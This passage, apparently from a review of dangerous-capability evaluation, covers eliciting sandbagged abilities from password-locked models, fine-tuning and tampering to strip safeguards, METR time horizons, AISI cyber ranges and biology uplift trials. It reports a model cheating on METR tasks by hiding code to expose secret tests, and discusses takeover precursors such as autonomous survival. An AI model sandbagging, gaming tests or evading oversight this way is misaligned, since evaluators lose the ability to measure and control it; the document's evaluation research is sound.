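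*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a kind that is harder to unlock, made with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, prompting methods such as including a few solved examples or writing the beginning of the answer recovered much of the hidden ability from both kinds. On programming tasks, prompting failed on the circuit-broken models, and only further training restored the ability. Steering didn't work on either type of task. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

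Two later studies retested models from that paper, and their results make the advice look less settled. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran the standard methods on several of these models. One password-locked model scored 58% when given five solved examples in the prompt, but averaged 28% after full fine-tuning, with a spread of 17 points between runs. The circuit-broken version of the same model scored 27% with solved examples and 58% after fine-tuning. Guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, so a tester who tried only one of these methods could have found almost no ability in one of the two models.

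The best method also varied by model when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to do badly. Solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test by 46 points and lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 36 points and Mistral-24B's by 44. A detection rate estimated on one model may be badly wrong for another.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tried a different version of steering, the method that had failed earlier. They recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models of their own, about as much as fine-tuning did, and 99%, 94% and 44% on three models released with *The Elicitation Game*. The earlier failure was therefore a null result about one version of steering and, like any null result, couldn't rule out that another version would work. Le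 and colleagues still couldn't restore coherent answers from a circuit-broken model. Their experiments on password-locked models also relied on recordings of each model's internal activity with the password present, which nobody would have for a model with an unknown hidden ability.

The most realistic test so far is a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and others, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, two of which had hidden abilities. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones had hidden abilities, without training the models. It classified one model correctly, missed one with a hidden ability, and wrongly flagged all three that had none. After another 80 hours, with fine-tuning allowed, it classified two correctly.

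The second team did much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models had them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test fully restored performance in both locked models, but it sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too. An evaluator can therefore use the higher score to judge how capable a model is, but can't treat the increase as proof that the model or its developer was hiding something.

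The success was also narrow. Fine-tuning on a different test didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse, so the evaluators needed at least one good answer to the task they were worried about. A perfect record on two models is weak evidence about the method in general, because by the calculation in the previous section it is compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 22%.

### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

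An elicitation method that recovers planted abilities has passed a test it could have failed, which most such methods have not done. How well it would recover abilities that nobody planted depends on how similar they are to planted ones. There are reasons to expect some differences that make them easier to recover and others that make them harder.

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than those a model learns in ordinary training. A password lock can be a simple rule, added near the end of training and easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this by training tiny models that were locked from the beginning. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock, which is still not many. The check doesn't address another problem they raise. They usually trained a model to be especially good at the task before locking it, so the hidden skill was easy to draw out. A real model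 might have learned the parts of a dangerous skill from millions of documents without ever combining them. The weaker behaviour in their experiments also gave reinforcement learning something to build on, and a real model may not provide that starting point.

But some planted abilities are probably harder to find than natural ones. In the auditing contest, people trained the models specifically to fool the other team. When testers miss a natural ability because their prompt was clumsy, nobody has deliberately hidden it from them.

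Researchers can also misjudge how much ability they have hidden in a model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines models meant to spot easy software flaws and hide their ability to spot hard ones. None of them fully kept the hidden ability, partly because even the original model couldn't find the hard flaws reliably. If testers fail to recover an ability from such a model, they may have used a bad method or there may have been little to recover. A password helps distinguish these cases because it lets researchers measure how much of the ability is left.

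Password-locked models have another limit, which I think people overlook when they cite these results. They only test whether a method can recover performance that some prompt would already produce. Naptime's gains came instead from tools, feedback and extra steps. An evaluator could therefore recover every hidden ability in a set of locked models and still underestimate a real model as badly as Meta underestimated GPT-4 Turbo.

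### Fine-tuning to find the worst case

A developer can also try to make a model as dangerous as possible and measure how capable it becomes. This is most useful before publishing the model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can do the same. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

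The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. First they used reinforcement learning to bring the refusal rate of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, close to zero without making the model less able. Then they trained one version to do well at biology and another at hacking.

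The biology version improved substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the trained version beat the human experts. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The trained version still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had made extra training data for that skill.

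The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on tests run with SecureBio, an outside group.

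Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. In larger simulated networks, neither it nor o3 achieved anything without hints. The biology version's improvement came mainly from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, though, and the browser helped it make progress on only 4% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on successful solutions and letting it choose between several possible next moves, but neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many tries when searching open-source code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone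 else's network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even a well-equipped attacker couldn't raise the model to "High" capability in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, because the researchers had OpenAI's training methods, which few attackers have, and every opportunity to find something alarming. The evidence is stronger for biology, where they found a method that worked and could see where it stopped working. In hacking, nothing worked, so they had less reason to think they had found the best approach. Most of the failures they saw there were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising ideas too early, and better scaffolds sometimes fix these. Wallace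 and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that others had got better results by having a model divide the work among several copies of itself.

They list other ways they might have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and, for hacking, included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't train the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They had some evidence that this would not have helped much, because o4-mini, whose training data hadn't been filtered in the same way, did no better on biology.

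The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If earlier testers underestimated o3, then showing that gpt-oss was no better is less reassuring. The comparison with other companies' open models is safer because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

### Tampering as a bound on weaker attacks

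Fine-tuning is one kind of model tampering, which covers any change to a model's weights or internal activity. Evaluators can also tamper with models that outsiders will never be able to modify. This gives evaluators more access than any user will have, so if tampering doesn't bring out an ability, clever prompts probably won't either.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether this reasoning holds in practice. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that someone could misuse. With one model released by other researchers, this gave them 65 versions. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model. The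 table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and three of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

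Representation rerouting appeared to work when the model was tested only with prompts. The model scored close to chance, and the best of five attacks raised its score by only two points. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost ability with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. So little training probably restored old knowledge rather than teaching the model the subject again. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

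The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. To make the test harder, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what new prompt attacks could achieve.

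The five exceptions show that this is a tendency, not a guarantee, and the 65 versions aren't independent checks because they all came from one small model. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack beat all the tampering. The experiment compared tampering only with changes to the prompt and didn't include anything like Naptime, so a score after fine-tuning isn't an upper limit on what the same model could do with better tools.

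Like any bound that depends on the testers' better access, the estimate covers only people with less access than the testers, such as customers who can only send prompts. It doesn't cover attackers who can download the weights. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had to rely on its researchers being better at fine-tuning than the attackers and having spent enough.

More recent work focuses on this harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to strip the safeguards from an open model, and that the concern is the few determined users who have both. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and defences, so that developers no longer choose their own. It measures how useful a model remains after an attack as well as how harmful it becomes, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well is little help to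 an attacker.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) considers attackers who choose their own data and training method and can train for as long as they like. It argues that defences against harmful fine-tuning erode as training continues. Evaluators who report that a model withstood tampering therefore need to state how much training they tried. Che and colleagues stopped at 16 steps, so their result for tamper attack resistance doesn't show what would happen after several thousand.

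## Graded task suites and projected upper bounds

Evaluators can look for the limit of a model's ability by giving it tasks ranging from very easy to very hard. If the model solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails nearly everything beyond it, its limit under those conditions is near that level. This method requires tasks that the model fails, and in 2026 the best-known task sets began to run out of them.

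### METR's time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the most widely used measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they called its 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

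METR, which originated the measure, pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of their successful times, or at an estimate when it has no usable times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people start without any background on the task, like new hires, so someone who already knew the project might finish a task rated at two hours much sooner.

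Each model then makes several attempts at each task, usually six to eight, and passes or fails each one. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls off. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

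Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is then only about 1 hour 11 minutes, while the curve predicts 30% success on 48-hour tasks. Predicted success falls gradually as tasks get longer and passes 50% at 12 hours, so anyone who reads the 12-hour horizon as the most the model can do will badly underestimate it.

How much retrying would help depends on why the model fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help on the mixed third, but probably not much on the third it always failed.

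METR calculates a confidence interval by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts in its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve. After doing this many times, it reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The interval measures how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. It doesn't cover errors in the human times, which are large. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four.

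Some critics think the hours mean very little. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks rarely punish mistakes and never require the model to deal with other agents. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, the growth rate of horizons would still be right. But a claim that some number of hours is safe depends directly on those times, so criticism of the times matters more for upper bounds than for trends.

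### When the tasks run out

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though none took longer than 30 hours. The next month, METR measured Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The suite has many tasks near the bottom of that interval, but the top is more than twice as long as the longest task, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from tasks the model failed.

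METR (2026) later showed how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 moves when analysts make other reasonable choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11h 59m |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7h 38m |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7h 11m |
| Leave out public tasks and correct the human times | 5h 20m |

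In the second row, a model that never failed a short task gets a lower score than the real Opus 4.6, even though it would be the better model. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If the suite had enough very long tasks, failures on them would keep the curve from shifting this way.

The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research problems that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. A few tasks can therefore move an estimate by 40% even when there is no evidence of contamination. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. The alternative estimates in the table all fall within the published interval.

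Mythos Preview saturated the suite, meaning that the hardest tasks were mostly solved. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of the model at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lower end of the interval is still informative because the suite has enough tasks of around eight hours to support it, but the upper end provides almost no information about the limit of the model's capability.

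Faulty tasks make saturation worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Removing them raised METR's estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. As a model improves, faulty tasks make up a growing share of its failures, and an evaluator who doesn't read the failed attempts may mistake those failures for the limit of its ability.

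Cheating caused a larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. In some attempts it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests it had to pass. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

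Marking the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, although it may just have taken the easier route, while marking them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding them isn't neutral either, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The choice had barely mattered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since counting its cheating as success only raised its horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. For Sol, METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its upper bound, that Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals, therefore rests on evidence from outside the suite, namely other test scores and the long-term trend.

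### Longer tasks, November 2026

In November, METR published results from harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

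The longer tasks restore the upper bound, though probably not for long. At that rate of growth, doubling the length of a suite's longest tasks keeps it useful for only another 3.6 months. Timing people also gets more expensive as tasks get longer, since a 100-hour task would occupy a professional for two and a half weeks. Evaluators can estimate task lengths instead, but by METR's own figures the estimates are less accurate than timings.

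METR also added open-ended tasks that a program can't mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures show a limit that a longer coding task wouldn't reveal, because the difficulty lies in judgement rather than length. They are also harder to interpret, since a person's opinion that a design isn't useful is less clear-cut than a failed program, and no scale places "design a useful evaluation" above or below a 27-hour coding task.

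A time horizon in hours applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work. Agents can also succeed less often in real work than their measured horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

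### Token limits and practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking in a similar way. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the newer projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

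Those estimates are based on attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens each. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but it also affects where their ability seems to end. In a later AISI test, a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, and the limit would have stopped the attack after about 3% of the tokens it used. A failure under that limit mostly shows that an attacker can't succeed by spending about $6 per attempt.

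More tokens don't always help. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw little improvement beyond five million. Evaluators have to check this for each model by plotting its score against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the budget caused some of the failures. If it has flattened, more tokens alone probably won't change the result, although a different scaffold might.

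AISI drew such curves, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, for "The Last Ones", a cyber range in which taking over a company network requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Counting steps shows partial progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide, but the average needs careful reading. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview took, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than a typical run by Opus 4.6. The main difference between the two models was that Mythos Preview sometimes got past the middle of the network and then completed the run.

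*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. The newer version of Mythos Preview also beat "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is clearer evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had beaten it.

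AISI warned at the time that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Success on such a range is therefore good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but it gives little evidence that the model could do so unnoticed. Failure is stronger evidence of a model's limits than it would be on a defended network, because nobody was trying to stop the model.

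### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two such models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The builders had planted a route through the earlier ranges, but not through this one. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the network's domains, and has to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

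GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The exact method described earlier for repeated trials gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 78% for the model's success rate on this range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. That record could overstate its success rate if the unfinished runs were the ones going badly. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

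Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that limit what this shows. Several made the attack easier:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.
- Nobody, human or AI, responded to alerts.
- A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines.
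- The software lacked any security patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their own connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

The router mistake mainly weakens the claim about the whole attack. The models skipped the first stage, which AISI had meant them to complete, and their success at the later stages doesn't show that they could have completed it. The mistake weakens the claim about skill less, because the models still had to compromise hardened systems with no planted flaw, and they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

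Other conditions probably made the result an underestimate. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve on it. The network also differed from most real ones, which could make the result too high or too low. It had no cloud services, which most companies use, but also no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines to break into. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided.

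Zero Energy gives a strong lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's ability but no upper bound. Once a model succeeds every time, a range can't show how much harder a network the model could handle. AISI has described the results as a minimum and expects the models can do more.

GPT-6 Astra hasn't solved any of the hardest tasks in another suite, FrontierCyber, which is run by the security company Irregular. The suite tests models on attacking real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, but no Elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels, and also solved no Elite challenges.

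The zero score on the Elite challenges is evidence that some attacks were beyond the model in this test. But both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the levels don't match how difficult the challenges are for a model. This weakens the bracket, which assumes that a model that fails at one level will also fail at higher levels. If the order is unreliable in the middle, evaluators can't be sure that the model would fail at every attack more ambitious than the Elite challenges. METR's suite has the same weakness, since human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

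### METR's projected bound for OpenAI's models

Developers often need to know how capable their next models could become before there is anything to test. In November 2025, METR used a three-step projection to estimate an upper bound on how capable OpenAI's models might become in the six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

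1. METR resampled its data, as it does for confidence intervals. Each resample gave a plausible horizon for the new model and a plausible rate of growth for OpenAI's models over the previous years.
2. In each resample, METR moved the model's horizon 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. It then extended the growth forward from there.
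3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which was a cautious estimate. April was about five months away, and the 60-day shift adds two more, for a total of seven. In that time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5 hours 24 minutes on METR's slower trend, which doubles every seven months, and to about 9 hours on the faster trend, which doubles every four months. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes at the faster rate, the model would have had to start at about 4 hours, well above METR's best estimate.

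METR expected most other ways of making this projection to give a result below 20 hours, so it based its safety argument on that figure. The dangers it considered were AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that can get and keep the money and computers it needs to run on its own, out of human control.

A model with a horizon under 20 hours would fail at least half the time on software projects longer than 20 hours. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the model would also fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks. METR argued that people using such unreliable work for research would have to review it, and that careful review takes more than 10% of the time needed to write the code oneself, at least in some areas. In those areas, review alone would keep the speedup below tenfold, however quickly the model writes. METR expected an AI acting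 on its own to need far more reliability still, because it would have to avoid fraud checks and the police, where a single mistake could be fatal.

METR also relied on experience showing that models do worse in real settings than in tests. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated a projected test score as a rough upper bound on real ability, although a test score is normally a lower bound.

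Tasks of about the right length provided a little direct evidence. Between them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it made five attempts at each of two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours, and all ten attempts failed. By the calculation used earlier for repeated failures, five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on each project, so the conclusion had to rest mostly on the trend.

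The argument also assumes that reviewers keep checking everything. A company under pressure might accept unreviewed code and go faster, but with more errors. And METR relied on several claims from OpenAI without verifying them, including that the company hadn't suppressed the model's abilities and had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically.

### How the projection compares with later results

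For OpenAI's models, the later measurements that METR vouched for stayed below the line of 13 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, according to akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal*. That figure appears to predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical error and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In late March, the longest horizon METR had published for any company's model was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Opus 4.6, so every OpenAI model it had measured by then was below the line.

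Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored 11.3 hours by METR's usual method, but this is weak support because the interval runs up to 40 hours and METR didn't trust the estimate.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 with an estimated horizon of 16 hours or more. METR had projected at most 13 hours 25 minutes for that month, but only for OpenAI's models, so this doesn't refute its forecast. It does show how little could be learned from the forecast about AI in general. A government that had read it as a limit on what any company would have by April would probably have been wrong, though the interval for Mythos Preview is wide enough that its true horizon could have been below that limit.

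A percentile from resampled data covers errors in measuring the trend, but not the chance that the trend changes. METR acknowledged this and made its conclusion conditional on no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing. It had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months, and one successful forecast for one company adds a little to that record.

The argument about 20 hours was also soon out of date. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, although the suites differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. METR had argued only that models below 20 hours didn't pose these two dangers. Passing that level doesn't mean a model is dangerous, but its developer needs a different argument that it is safe.

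### Precursor abilities and early warning

METR treated the abilities to do AI research quickly and to survive independently as precursors to an AI takeover, so that testers could rule out a takeover by showing that models had neither.

Testing for a precursor gives no warning of harm that doesn't require the precursor. METR itself gives the example of a model that a company already uses for its own work, which could sabotage safety research there without being able to survive on its own or speed up research tenfold. Testing also gives no warning if the precursor and the dangerous ability first appear in the same model, as Barnett and Thiergart fear.

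Even when the precursor comes first, the warning may be too short to use. Suppose a precursor appears at a 10-hour horizon and the danger at 40 hours, two doublings later. Developers have 14 months to prepare if horizons double every seven months, but only about seven months if they double every 3.6 months. In the faster case, a company that tests every six months might not find the precursor until about a month before the danger appears.

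Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testing tracks dangerous capabilities over time. They describe how testing can fail if evaluators underestimate how dangerous current models are, or if they notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities grow and to competition between developers.

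In a much simpler model, the delay depends only on how often evaluators test and how likely each round is to detect an existing ability. If they test every T months and each round detects the ability with probability q, the ability appears on average half an interval before the next round, and detection takes an average of 1/q rounds, counting that one. The average delay is therefore T × (1/q − 1/2). With tests every three months, it is about 1.8 months if each round catches the ability 90% of the time, and 4.5 months if each round catches it half the time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 2.4-fold in those 4.5 months.

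Better or more frequent tests shorten the delay. If no round can detect the ability, q is zero and the warning never comes. The formula treats each round as an independent chance of detection, which isn't true if evaluators keep using the same method.

Competition can make both T and q worse, because a company in a hurry leaves less time to test. METR had about two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its work. It sent OpenAI a draft of its report two days later.

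Sudden improvements are hard to catch with any testing schedule. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and METR or AISI might test those two models one after the other. Counting the steps a model completes can give earlier notice, as it did on "The Last Ones", where Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the network before any model reached the end.

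A result on a company's private model can give network defenders early warning. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and expects downloadable models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

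## Human trials and evidence from real use

Task suites mostly measure what a model can do alone. To assess the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen, evaluators also need uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Other evidence comes from how models perform in real work and from past incidents.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that can use the model or a control group that can't, then give both groups the same task. If people chose their own group, those who chose AI might also be better with computers, and nobody could tell whether the model or their computer skills had helped them. The control group usually has internet access, since an attacker would have it anyway. Before the trial starts, the researchers pick an endpoint, which is the result they will use to compare the groups,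 such as the share of people who finish the task.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose 10% of people can do a task without AI and 20% can do it with AI. With 20 people in each group, about two would be expected to succeed without AI and four with it, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide. The trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

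Few trials are that large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. The 16 trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees also described problems that drug trials mostly don't have. A company may update its model during the trial, and people in the control group may use AI unintentionally because so many products now include it. Users are also getting better at working with AI, so a result for this year's novices may not hold for next year's.

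The people running three of the 16 trials didn't expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons. If researchers are more likely to hold back alarming results, the published trials will look more reassuring than the full set.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

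The trial measured whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do these tasks. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

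Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the result is compatible with a rate with AI as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%.

The interval is so wide because few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

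Most of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, against 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence, in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

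The top of that interval is the closest the trial comes to an upper bound, and Hong and colleagues think it probably rules out a gain of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task. The bound applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI, eight weeks to work, a fully equipped laboratory and models from mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

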